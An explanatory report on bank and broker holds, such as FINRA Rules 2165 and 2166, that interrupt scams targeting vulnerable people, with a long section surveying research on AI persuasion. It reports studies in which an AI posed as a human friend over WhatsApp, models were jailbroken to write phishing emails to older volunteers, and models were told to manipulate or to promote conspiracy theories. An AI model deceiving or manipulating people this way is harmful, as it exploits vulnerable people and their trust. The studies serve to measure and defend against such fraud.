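# Third-party circuit breakers against AI-powered persuasion of vulnerable people

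## What a third-party circuit breaker is

A third-party circuit breaker is a pause or check between a person's decision and its effect, imposed by someone other than that person or whoever persuaded them. Banks and brokers already use several kinds. A bank may delay a transfer if staff suspect a scammer talked the customer into it, a broker may call a relative the customer named in advance, and a cashier may ask what a cash withdrawal is for. Firms developed these checks to stop human fraudsters. AI systems can now hold long, tailored conversations with many people at once, for criminals and ordinary companies alike, and the banks' methods are an obvious place to look for ways to interrupt this persuasion.

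### One scam, from pop-up to wire

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, described to Congress a scam that began in December 2024 with a pop-up window on an older person's computer (FTC, 2025). The window gave a phone number for the "Microsoft Help Desk". When the person called, a scammer said that an unauthorised transaction had appeared on the person's account and that the person's emails and phones were no longer secure. The scammer gained the person's trust just by seeming to work for a well-known company and offering to deal with a frightening problem. The scammer then told the person to wire $49,500 to an account at an American bank, and the person sent the money.

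At least three firms could have interrupted the sequence before that point. The browser maker could have blocked the window. The phone company could have blocked the number or warned that it did not belong to Microsoft. The customer's bank was best placed, because its staff could see the customer, the sum and the payee together. They could have held the wire for a day and asked who had told the customer to send it. The wire went through, but the customer quickly reported it to the FTC, which alerted an FBI unit called the Recovery Asset Team. The team saved the money by getting a fourth firm, the receiving bank, to freeze the full amount.

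Other scams run for far longer. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes how a cryptocurrency investment scam usually unfolds. A text message or a dating-app match leads to a chat on a messaging platform, then to a group of supposed market insiders, then to a fake trading site that shows fake profits. The scammers offer loans so the victim can invest more, and they demand invented taxes and fees when the victim tries to withdraw. A bank may get several chances to step in, but by the first one the victim already has an adviser they trust and, soon after, an account that appears to be growing.

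Few of these victims raise the alarm themselves. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of such scams, and 78 per cent of them did not know they were being defrauded. One was about to sell her house to invest $500,000. The basic reason to involve an outsider is that the victim, who has the most power to stop the payment, sees no reason to do so.

### The terms

An intermediary is a firm or person that a message, call, conversation or payment must pass through. In the help-desk case, the phone company and both banks were intermediaries.

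The help-desk case was also an authorised payment scam, a fraud in which scammers persuade the victim to make the payment personally. In Britain this is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud. In another of the FTC's cases, an older adult received a fake email about a security subscription in October 2024 and rang the number in it, much as in the first case, but the scammers then took over the account and wired $50,000 themselves. A bank can fight that kind of theft by checking that the person giving the order is really the customer. The same check does nothing against an authorised scam, because the real customer is giving the order and means to send the money.

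Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, including by giving good reasons. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. A salesman who argues for gold with real price charts is persuading, but he is manipulating if he invents the charts or times his call for the week after a funeral because grief makes people easier to sway. The GAO, the audit office of the United States Congress, describes scams as a method of fraud that uses deception or manipulation. In most scams, manipulation is easy to identify because someone is lying about who they are. It is much harder to identify when a salesman or chatbot tells no lies. Bank staff usually don't hear the conversation in either case, so they have to judge from the payment and what the customer tells them.

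Vulnerability means heightened susceptibility to harm, whether lasting, as with dementia, or temporary, as with grief, loneliness or panic. Rules tend to cover the lasting kind because it is easier to define. According to *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, a broker may place a temporary hold for a "specified adult", meaning anyone aged 65 or over, or a younger adult who the firm reasonably believes is unable to protect their own interests because of an impairment. Age is a crude proxy for vulnerability. People over 60 accounted for about 37 per cent of the losses in the FBI's 2025 figures, so most of the money came from complainants who were younger or gave no age. The help-desk victim may have had good judgement but been frightened for half an hour. FINRA has since proposed a shorter delay that would cover customers of any age.

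### Where the name comes from

The term "circuit breaker" came to finance from electrical engineering. After the crash of October 1987, American stock exchanges adopted rules that stop trading when prices fall too far in a day. Under the current rules, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index halts trading in all American shares for fifteen minutes, unless it happens late in the day, and a 20 per cent fall ends trading until the next morning. Panic grows when people trade quickly, and a halt gives them time to find out what is going on. Holds on payments rely on the same reasoning. UK ministers said in an October 2024 press release, *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*, that longer delays would give banks time to "break the spell" of the fraudster.

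The comparison fails because a market halt stops everyone, while a hold stops one customer because an employee or a piece of software suspects that the customer has fallen for a lie. A market halt also has a public trigger and implies nothing about any one trader's judgement. If the suspicion behind a hold is wrong, the customer risks missing the deadline on a house purchase while everyone else's payments go through, and may well feel insulted too. Each hold therefore needs a justification specific to that customer, which a market halt does not need.

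### What counts and what does not

Public education comes before any particular decision. A leaflet on help-desk scams may reach people months before they see a scam pop-up, and they have to remember it while frightened. Removing content, such as a fake trading site, stops everyone from seeing it but doesn't stop a payment by a victim who already has. A refund comes after the loss and changes who bears it, while the scammer keeps the money. Guardianship goes further than any of these. A court finds that an adult cannot manage their own affairs and gives someone else the power to decide, often for years. After a temporary hold, the customer normally still makes the decision.

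The freeze in the help-desk case is a borderline example, because the money had left the victim's account but the scammers had not yet got away with it. It counts as a circuit breaker if the "effect" of the decision is the loss of the money. That seems the sensible reading, since the aim is to prevent that loss.

A bank's pop-up warning counts as a circuit breaker if it appears after the customer has entered a payment and the payment is held until the customer responds. It is a weak one, because the customer can click through it in a second, perhaps while the scammer tells them over the phone which button to press. The same warning on the bank's home page is public education, because no payment is being held.

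A daughter with power of attorney becomes part of a circuit breaker when her mother's bank stops a wire and calls her, or when the two have arranged that large payments need both signatures. Holding the power is not enough, because in most places it lets the daughter act for her mother but leaves her mother free to act too, for as long as she has the mental capacity to do so. The mother could wire $49,500 without her daughter hearing of it. Relatives and carers, as well as strangers, also commit financial exploitation, the wrongful taking or use of a vulnerable person's money, and a daughter who talked her mother into a payment is not a third party to it.

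The same software can be a third-party circuit breaker in one case and not in another, depending on who is persuading the user. A chatbot that suggests a break does not meet the definition if it has been doing the persuading. It also doesn't impose a pause, and there may be no pending decision to delay. But suppose a scammer on the phone gets someone to wire money to a "help desk", and the AI assistant they ask for help refuses to continue until they have called the bank on the number printed on their card. That refusal is a circuit breaker, because the scammer is the persuader and the company that runs the assistant is an intermediary.

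### How much money people lose

People reported $20.877 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2025, up from $16.6 billion in 2024. Those over 60 reported $7.748 billion of the 2025 total, up 59 per cent in a year, with an average loss of $38,500. Some of the total comes from ransomware and data breaches rather than persuasion, but fraud makes up about 85 per cent, including $8.6 billion from investment scams. The FBI's crime types do not separate payments victims made themselves from payments thieves made in their name, so the total for authorised payment scams is unknown. Complaints that mention AI account for $893 million, which is probably a serious undercount because many victims do not realise that the scam involved AI.

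People aged 60 and over reported more than $3 billion in fraud losses to the FTC for 2025, five times the figure for 2020, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). This total can't be added to the FBI's because the two overlap. The FTC's database draws on nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, as The Spokesman-Review reports in *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

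Reported losses understate the total because most victims never report. The FTC estimates that older adults actually lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that the scale of underreporting "is not well understood", particularly for large losses. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates losses of $148.2 billion for all ages, as reposted in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). But the group's total, cryptocurrency figure and AI figure are each roughly seven times the FBI's, so its estimate looks like the FBI's count with a multiplier applied rather than a separate measurement. The GAO has recommended a government-wide estimate and a common definition of scams, but the FBI disagreed with both recommendations.

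The distribution of losses matters more for circuit breakers than the total. Only 6 per cent of the older victims in the FTC's data lost $100,000 or more, but they account for 70 per cent of the age group's reported losses, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). A check that applied only to very large transfers would inconvenience few customers and could cover much of the money lost, at least where victims send it in large amounts.

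### Why a payment can be interrupted

Payments have four features that make them suitable for a circuit breaker. First, a payment is a discrete act, made at a particular moment, for a stated sum, to a particular account, so there is something definite to hold.

An intermediary also sees the transaction. Scammers know this and steer victims towards routes where intermediaries see less. In what the FBI calls gold courier scams, victims hand cash or precious metals to someone who comes to collect them. The FBI received only about 725 complaints of these scams in 2025, but the losses came to $311.8 million, or some $430,000 per complaint. A bank may see the customer withdraw savings at the start of such a scam, but it does not see the handover.

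Delaying a payment is worth the drawbacks because payments are hard to reverse once sent. The Recovery Asset Team froze 58 per cent of the money in the 3,900 cases it took up in 2025, which is a good rate for money already sent, but those cases were a small selection in which the money was easier than usual to freeze. For victims over 60, the team froze $32.9 million, about 0.4 per cent of what that age group reported losing. Investment scams were by far the costliest type for older people, yet they made up only 64 of the 642 cases with older victims, probably because victims of these scams find out late and cryptocurrency moves fast.

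Finally, the intermediary is separate from the persuader. The bank in the help-desk case had not urged the customer to send the wire and had nothing to gain from it except perhaps a small fee, which gave its questions some credibility. A broker pushing his own fraudulent investment lacks this independence, as does a company that could interrupt a conversation when its own chatbot is the persuader.

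Much of what a persuader can bring about happens gradually, and no firm processes it. Over months of conversations, for example, someone may come to distrust their doctor or stop speaking to a sister. A hold has nothing to act on in such cases unless the influence eventually leads to a payment or some other act that an outsider can see.

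## What AI changes about persuading individuals

AI could make each conversation more convincing or tailor it more closely to the listener. It could also make conversations so cheap that one operator can run thousands at once. Its influence might last for weeks, which matters most when the persuasion is gradual and leaves no transaction for a bank to hold. Experiments clearly show that AI can change opinions in a single conversation. The evidence on the other points is more mixed, and very little of it comes from people who lost money.

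### How convincing one conversation is

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement out of 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinions 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message it had written. Models persuaded best when told to supply facts and evidence, shifting opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when told only to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

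Persuasive AI doesn't require an account with a large AI company. Extra training raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching one version of GPT-4o.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled earlier studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The standardised difference was 0.02, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. Results varied with the model, the type of conversation and the subject.

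In live conversations, AI has been more persuasive than people who were paid to succeed. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a quiz experiment with 1,242 participants. Some quiz takers chatted with a human and others with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and the human persuaders earned it by getting them to choose an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers followed the AI 67.5 per cent of the time and the humans 59.9 per cent. The AI's lead was larger when the assigned answer was wrong, at 45.7 per cent to 35.4 per cent.

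*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 top prize. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did, and 8.2 points further than randomly chosen laypeople. Its advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters the researchers had coached. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could barely tell true claims from false ones.

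### Tailoring to the individual

Many people worry that AI will be more persuasive if it knows someone's age, politics or personality. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), with 900 people in short online debates. Participants debated either a human or GPT-4, and some opponents had basic demographic data about the participant. When GPT-4 had the data, the odds that participants moved towards their opponent's view were 81.2 per cent higher than with a human opponent. An earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), found that the odds were only 21.3 per cent higher when GPT-4 didn't have the data, a difference that chance could explain.

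Isolating the effect of the data, though, requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. The paper originally reported that difference as statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues later found a calculation error and withdrew the claim (*Author Correction*, 2026). The corrected estimate is 48.7 per cent higher odds, with a margin of error running from slightly lower odds to more than double, so tailoring may have helped a lot or not at all.

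Hackenburg and colleagues' far larger political experiments give a more precise answer. They tried three ways of giving models personal information and found an average gain of 0.43 points, with no method adding more than one point. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* found more support for tailoring, as messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological traits shifted their attitudes and stated intentions in marketing, politics and health. But stated intentions are weak evidence of what people will do, and the larger study suggests that tailoring adds little once the AI already argues well.

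Choosing the right target helps scammers more than choosing the right words. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to work there. Workers had to learn a target's age, job, family background and investment experience in the first few chats. They dropped people who had little money or kept expressing doubts, and continued with those who seemed lonely and eager to talk. An experiment that assigns listeners at random can't measure the benefit of this selection. AI lets workers write fluently in languages they don't speak, which widens their choice of targets.

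### Influence over weeks

Some of the effect of one conversation can last for months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained after a month. They followed up on the contest with experts five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

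If scams work at all like this, a bank that holds a payment for a day or two shouldn't expect the persuasion to wear off by itself. The delay is useful because it gives someone else time to reach the customer.

Most serious scammers also keep talking to their victims, so how long the effect of one conversation lasts matters less than whether an AI can stay convincing over many. In the quiz, Liu and colleagues found that the AI's influence waned over the ten questions, apparently because quiz takers learned that its advice was unreliable, while the human persuaders' influence did not. A victim of an investment scam rarely gets such accurate feedback, and the scammer may even let them withdraw a little of the fake profit early on.

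### The experiments closest to fraud

Three experiments come closer to what criminals do. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a harmful link, to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people (11 per cent) clicked. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the researchers used nine different emails, five of which drew clicks.

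The study had no younger participants and no emails written by people, so it can't show that either age or AI made the difference. The volunteers knew they were in a study of emails, which may have made them more careful than usual, and people who click are still several steps away from losing money. One of those who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently come close to losing money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

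An earlier experiment did compare AI with human experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54 per cent of recipients clicked on emails that AI had researched and written without human help, the same rate as for emails written by experts. In the control group, 12 per cent clicked.

Unlike phishing, which exploits a moment's inattention, a romance-baiting scam takes weeks, because the scammer gains the victim's trust as a friend or partner before proposing a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues simulated the trust-building stage with 22 people, who each texted two partners on WhatsApp for a week. The participants thought both partners were human, but one was software built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The software had a backstory, kept summaries of earlier chats, made small typing errors and waited before replying.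 Both partners followed an agenda based on real scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each tried to get the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46 per cent of participants and the humans with 18 per cent. Participants also gave the AI higher trust scores.

These percentages amount to roughly ten people against four. Another ten people enrolled but dropped out. The human partners had six hours of training and did the job as part of their normal work, so they had far less practice than real scammers and less reason to try hard. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle game, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the experiment shows that software can pass as a friend for a week. The AI did this with short messages, typically 10 to 30 words, without the many facts that AI used to beat the debaters. Participants praised it as a good listener,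 and one called its company "almost addictive".

### What a scammer costs

AI's effect on cost is easier to estimate than its effect on trust, though any estimate depends on guesses. The table compares one human scammer with an AI system that does the same chatting. The reply times come from the contest between AI and the debaters, and the other figures are illustrative assumptions. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word.

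| | Human scammer | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write a reply | 95 seconds | Under 1 second |
| Replies per target per day (assumed) | 30 | 30 |
| Working day (assumed) | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Targets at once | About 15 | No fixed limit |
| Use of the model per reply (assumed) | None | 3 requests, each with 4,000 tokens in and 100 out |
| Price (assumed) | Whatever the worker costs | $3 per million tokens in, $15 per million out |
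| Cost per target per day | Worker's daily cost divided by 15 | About $1.20 |

On these numbers, the AI costs about $18 a day to handle the 15 targets that one person could manage, so it saves money only if the person costs more than that. But real workers copy and paste from scripts and may run dozens of chats at once. If a worker can handle 40 targets, the AI costs about $49 a day for the same number, and a worker who costs less than that is cheaper. This fits what insiders told Gressel and colleagues, that trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI.

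Either way, the cost is tiny next to the takings. Two months of AI conversation would cost about $73 per target. People over 60 who reported losses to the FBI in 2025 lost an average of $38,500, so a scammer would cover the AI bill if about one target in 500 paid that much. Cheap conversation therefore helps a scammer's profit margin less than it helps the business grow. With software, a scammer can expand without having to recruit, house and guard more workers in a compound that the police can raid.

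Cheaper AI would also make poorer people worth targeting. If a scammer could take only $2,000 from each victim, he would need to succeed with one target in 27 to cover his costs at the prices above, but with only about one in 270 if prices fell by 90%. A bank that checked only very large transfers would miss these victims.

Real scam operations had not gone this far when Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, from late 2024 into 2025. All 34 reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies from the chat history. Gangs routinely used face-swapping software for the short video calls that reassure a doubtful target. A few were testing systems that let one worker answer several victims at once. But no one reported that AI ran the whole trust-building stage, let alone a complete scam, and the gangs left the final push for money to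 their most skilled staff.

The gangs may have automated more since then, because early chatting occupied 87 per cent of the workers in the compound division the researchers mapped. For now, the fully automated romance scam is an extrapolation from a week-long experiment and a set of interviews, as is the idea that scammers would take more money from each victim by using AI. The FBI's count of complaints that mention AI doesn't settle either point, since someone may mention AI in a complaint because of one fake photograph.

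### Who is more susceptible

It seems obvious that AI would find vulnerable people easier to persuade. The experiments support this only in part.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) asked 74 people aged 65 to 83 and 56 students whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five in two cases, switching a runaway trolley to another track and pushing a man off a footbridge. After each answer, participants read a counterargument from ChatGPT. About a third reversed their judgement. Older people changed their ratings more in the switch case, and in the footbridge case older people with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to give way. These tests were exploratory, and no participant reported a history of dementia. The study also had no human persuader, so older people might have given way just as readily to a person.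 Neither answer is simply correct, so a change of mind wasn't necessarily a mistake.

Evidence on misleading AI suggests the opposite. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), people saw both sound and deliberately misleading AI explanations. Trust in the misleading ones fell more among older users than younger ones, and it fell most among people aged 65 and over, though the study included few of them.

How people think may matter more than how old they are. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people who liked effortful thinking more gave way to the AI less often, by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation on the scale. Of the ten traits measured, this was the only one whose link held up after correction for the number of tests. Expertise in physics, logic or probability gave no detectable protection. If careful thinking protects people,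 anything that interrupts it, such as panic or exhaustion, could make a normally sceptical person temporarily easy to persuade. The experiments did not test this, but it fits the way help-desk scammers frighten people before asking for money.

AI's edge over human persuaders also holds across most groups of people, not just a susceptible minority. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with experts and laypeople and found a significant AI advantage in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups they checked. The advantage was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points versus 5.4).

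Most of these participants had signed up for paid online studies, so they are a poor guide to how someone with dementia, or a man widowed last month, would respond to a patient and flattering correspondent. It remains unproven that vulnerable people in general are more persuadable by AI, though it may well be true of some of them. The case for protecting them doesn't depend on this, because gangs target lonely people with savings, and a retired person who loses those savings has little chance to earn them back.

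### From a changed opinion to a payment

Most of the experiments measured opinions, so they don't show whether an AI that is better at changing minds is also better at getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14,779 British adults with real petitions and donations. AI conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, and raised donations by about eight pence per person.

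The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, though comparisons this small could have missed a moderate link. There are plausible reasons for the mismatch. Supplying facts was effective at changing opinions but was the least effective strategy for getting signatures. Helping people plan how to sign, or moving them from small commitments to larger ones, produced more signatures. Opinion change also came mostly from people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An AI can therefore get people to act without changing their opinions much, and an opinion survey would miss that effect.

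How well AI persuades people to give money varies with what they are giving up. In the last of their experiments with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did, and its gain over a neutral chat was more than three times theirs. When people made a new donation decision four and a half months later, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) also found that AI-written appeals raised slightly more money than human-written ones.

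*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations with a Google model against one-sided information cards, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance test, people split an imaginary sum between two funds and could then stake on their choice a small bonus that seemed real. Those who talked to the AI were more likely than those who read the cards to switch their preferred fund and to stake the bonus. In the public policy and health tests, the AI changed some beliefs but had no significant effect on whether people gave up money. Results differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. Telling the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, made it use them far more often but did not get more people to stake the bonus than giving it only a hidden goal.

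Similarly, a chatbot can change which product people choose without making them willing to pay more for it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,012 people chose a free e-book. When a chatbot promoted certain books, 61.2 per cent of people picked one of them, against 22.4 per cent with an ordinary search page that listed them near the top. Fewer than one in four of the people it steered noticed any bias. But the chatbot did not make people more willing to turn down a dollar to keep their book.

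Nobody can calculate from these experiments how many people would send an AI their savings. Giving away a pound that a researcher has just handed over is a small sacrifice, and people may guard their own savings much more carefully. On the other hand, victims do send large sums to human scammers after weeks of lies, and an ethics committee would not let researchers deceive people that way. The experiments show that AI can change what people do as well as what they think, but evidence about large losses has to come from actual fraud.

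### Using AI to correct false beliefs

The same ability can be used to strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. In the first of their four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Arguing for the truth had no clear advantage on average, although very large changes in belief were more often toward the truth.

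The researchers then revealed the deception to the people the AI had misled, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. In another experiment, instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracies by about two-thirds.

A bank or an AI assistant might use such a conversation while a payment is on hold, to debunk the scammer's story before the money leaves. This would be much harder than in the experiment, where participants had only just formed their false belief, had no money at stake and heard from the researchers themselves that it was based on lies. A scam victim may have come to love or trust the scammer over months, and the scammer can phone during the hold to answer every objection.

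## Temporary holds on suspicious payments

A temporary hold is a time-limited delay that a bank or broker places on a payment or trade it suspects results from fraud or exploitation. It acts on the money, so staff don't need to know whether a person or an AI system persuaded the customer. The legal difficulty is that a bank's basic job is to follow its customers' instructions about their money, and the victim of an authorised payment scam has given a valid instruction.

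### Why firms need permission to wait

The leading British case is *Philipp v Barclays Bank*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in July 2023. In 2018 a fraudster who claimed to be working with the authorities convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that their savings were at risk. She told Barclays to send £700,000, in two payments, to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She later sued the bank, arguing that it should have spotted the signs of fraud and not made the payments.

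The court held that Barclays owed her no such duty. When a customer personally gives a clear instruction, the bank must carry it out promptly, even if the payment is unwise. Philipp's lawyers relied on an older rule that a bank must pause if it has reason to suspect that someone acting for the customer, such as a company director, is stealing from the customer. The court reasoned that this rule did not apply because a thieving director has no real authority to give the order, whereas Philipp had full authority over her own money, even though she was deceived into sending it.

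The ruling protected a bank that had done too little, but under the same principle, a bank that delays a genuine payment, such as a house deposit, on a mistaken suspicion breaches its duty to pay promptly unless the contract or a statute allows the delay. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of these scams. This gives them a strong motive to delay suspicious payments, but the refund requirement does not itself entitle them to do so.

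American brokers have similar fears, and prices can also move while they wait. Suppose a broker delays a customer's sale of $200,000 of shares for ten days to check for fraud. If there was no fraud and the shares fell 8 per cent in the meantime, the customer is $16,000 worse off and may sue the broker. For years, strict privacy laws also made it hard for advisers to step in when a client seemed confused or coerced, as Rice Business describes in *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*.

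Mutual funds, which pool many investors' money, also have a statutory deadline, normally seven days, for paying investors who cash in their shares. On 18 November 2026, the US Senate passed a bill to let funds freeze suspicious withdrawals by older investors. The bill was awaiting the president's signature when Almazora (2026) reported the vote in *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions*. It allows a delay of up to 15 business days, with a possible 10-day extension, according to Legis1, a site that tracks legislation.

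The usual legal solution is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from liability if it intervenes in good faith and follows set conditions. FINRA's Rule 2165, the main American rule for brokers, protects a firm only from liability under FINRA's own rules (such as those against misusing customers' money or being slow to transfer an account), so a customer can still sue. State laws often protect firms more. In 2016 NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, published a model law that gives brokers and investment advisers immunity from civil claims if they act in good faith and with reasonable care.

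Some firms may not need a special rule, because their account agreements already let them delay suspicious orders. SIFMA (2026), a trade group for large brokers, asked FINRA to make clear that firms can keep using those contractual rights instead of the safe harbour.

### How a hold works under Rule 2165

Rule 2165 took effect in February 2018. Brokers may use it but don't have to. At first it covered only money or securities leaving an account, but FINRA extended it to trades in 2022.

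Suppose a 78-year-old widow phones her broker and asks to sell $180,000 of shares and wire the money to an account she has never used. She says a friend has found her a better investment, but she won't name the friend. The rule covers her because she is over 65, regardless of how mentally sharp she is.

The broker must also reasonably believe that someone has financially exploited her, is doing so, has tried to, or will try to. The rule sets no percentage or checklist for this, but the firm needs more than a vague unease and doesn't need proof. The new account, the secrecy and the unusual sum would probably be enough together, while her age alone would not. State regulators have asked FINRA for guidance on what counts as a reasonable belief (NASAA, 2026).

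The employee who takes her call can't impose the hold alone. A supervisor or someone in the firm's compliance or legal department has to decide. They may stop the sale and the wire, but the widow's ordinary bill payments should continue unless those look suspicious too. The hold then runs as follows:

- **At once:** the firm starts an internal review of the facts.
- **Within two business days:** it tells everyone who has authority over the account, and any trusted contact the widow has named, about the hold and the reason for it. It may leave out anyone it suspects of exploiting her.
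- **After 15 business days:** the hold expires, unless the review has supported the firm's suspicion. In that case the firm can add 10 business days.
- **After 25 business days:** the firm can add another 30, but only if it has reported the matter to a state regulator, a state agency or a court.
- **After 55 business days, or eleven weeks:** the firm's power to extend the hold runs out.

A state agency or a court can also end the hold early or extend it. The agency is often adult protective services, the state or county social workers who investigate abuse and exploitation of older and disabled adults. They can visit the widow at home and find out who the "friend" is, which a broker would struggle to do. But they generally can't force help on an adult who has the mental capacity to refuse it. If nobody else has stepped in when the hold expires and the widow still wants to send the money,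 the broker normally has to send it.

A firm can therefore hold a payment for five weeks under Rule 2165 without reporting it to any agency, although state law may require a report much sooner. The rule itself requires someone outside the firm to know about the case when the firm uses the long extension.

### The changes FINRA has proposed

On 13 August 2026, FINRA asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator that must approve its rules, to lengthen these holds and create a new kind. FINRA (2026) proposes adding three extensions of 30 business days each, which would raise the maximum under Rule 2165 from 55 to 145 business days, or 29 weeks.

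The new extensions were proposed because investigations are slow. An association of adult protective services staff told FINRA that exploitation cases can take more than a year, according to *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (InvestmentNews, 2026). A firm could use the extensions only if it kept following up with the authority, had received no response and still reasonably believed that the exploitation was continuing. Once the hold passed 55 days, the firm would also have to notify trusted contacts and others with authority over the account.

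A weakness of these conditions is that they allow the extra 90 days when an agency fails to respond, and silence from an overworked office isn't evidence that the customer is a victim. Although the delay could protect her retirement savings, she could go without a large part of them for seven months if the firm's suspicion is wrong. Chris Iacovella, who heads the American Securities Association, another industry group, told FINRA that firms should be able to intervene without "months-long freezes" for investors who have done nothing wrong. Some critics also want independent review of holds.

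The other main change is Rule 2166, which FINRA calls a "speed bump". It would let a broker delay a payment or trade for up to 10 business days if it reasonably believed that fraud was involved. The rule would cover any adult customer, regardless of age or impairment. FINRA had suggested five days in January 2026, but firms and advocacy groups wanted longer. FINRA accepted that ten days would give staff more time to investigate, reach the customer and perhaps arrange to meet in person.

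Rule 2166 fits scams better than Rule 2165. A frightened 45-year-old man can be fooled by a fake help-desk call just as his mother can, but his broker currently has no FINRA safe harbour for delaying his wire transfer. A two-week hold would also give a relative or police officer time to talk to him.

The SEC appears not to have decided yet. Its *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page shows no order on the proposal among the releases from 15 October to 23 November 2026, and FINRA's *Notices* page listed no adoption of either change at the start of December. By law the SEC can take up to 240 days after publishing a proposal for comment, so the decision could come as late as spring 2027.

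### Bank holds in American states, Britain and Singapore

FINRA's rules apply only to brokers. They matter because many older Americans keep their largest savings in brokerage accounts. But the help-desk victim's $49,500 wire came from a bank, and American banks get their power to hold payments mainly from state law.

State laws and bills allow banks to take some steps against suspected exploitation and require them to take others. In Texas, a bank that has reported suspected exploitation of a customer who is over 65 or disabled may hold the transaction for 10 business days, and must impose a hold if adult protective services or the police ask for one. A Pennsylvania bill would allow bank employees to freeze transactions if they believed a fraudster was targeting an elderly person. It would also require banks to alert protective services and the police in certain cases, such as when the victim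 has diminished cognitive capacity. The state Senate had approved the bill, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Senate OKs bill allowing banks to freeze senior fraud* (2026), though that alone does not make it law.

The Texas approach is sensible. A bank clerk working from a few odd details may easily be wrong, so the law leaves the decision to the bank. A police officer who asks for a hold usually knows something the bank doesn't, so there's less reason to let the bank refuse.

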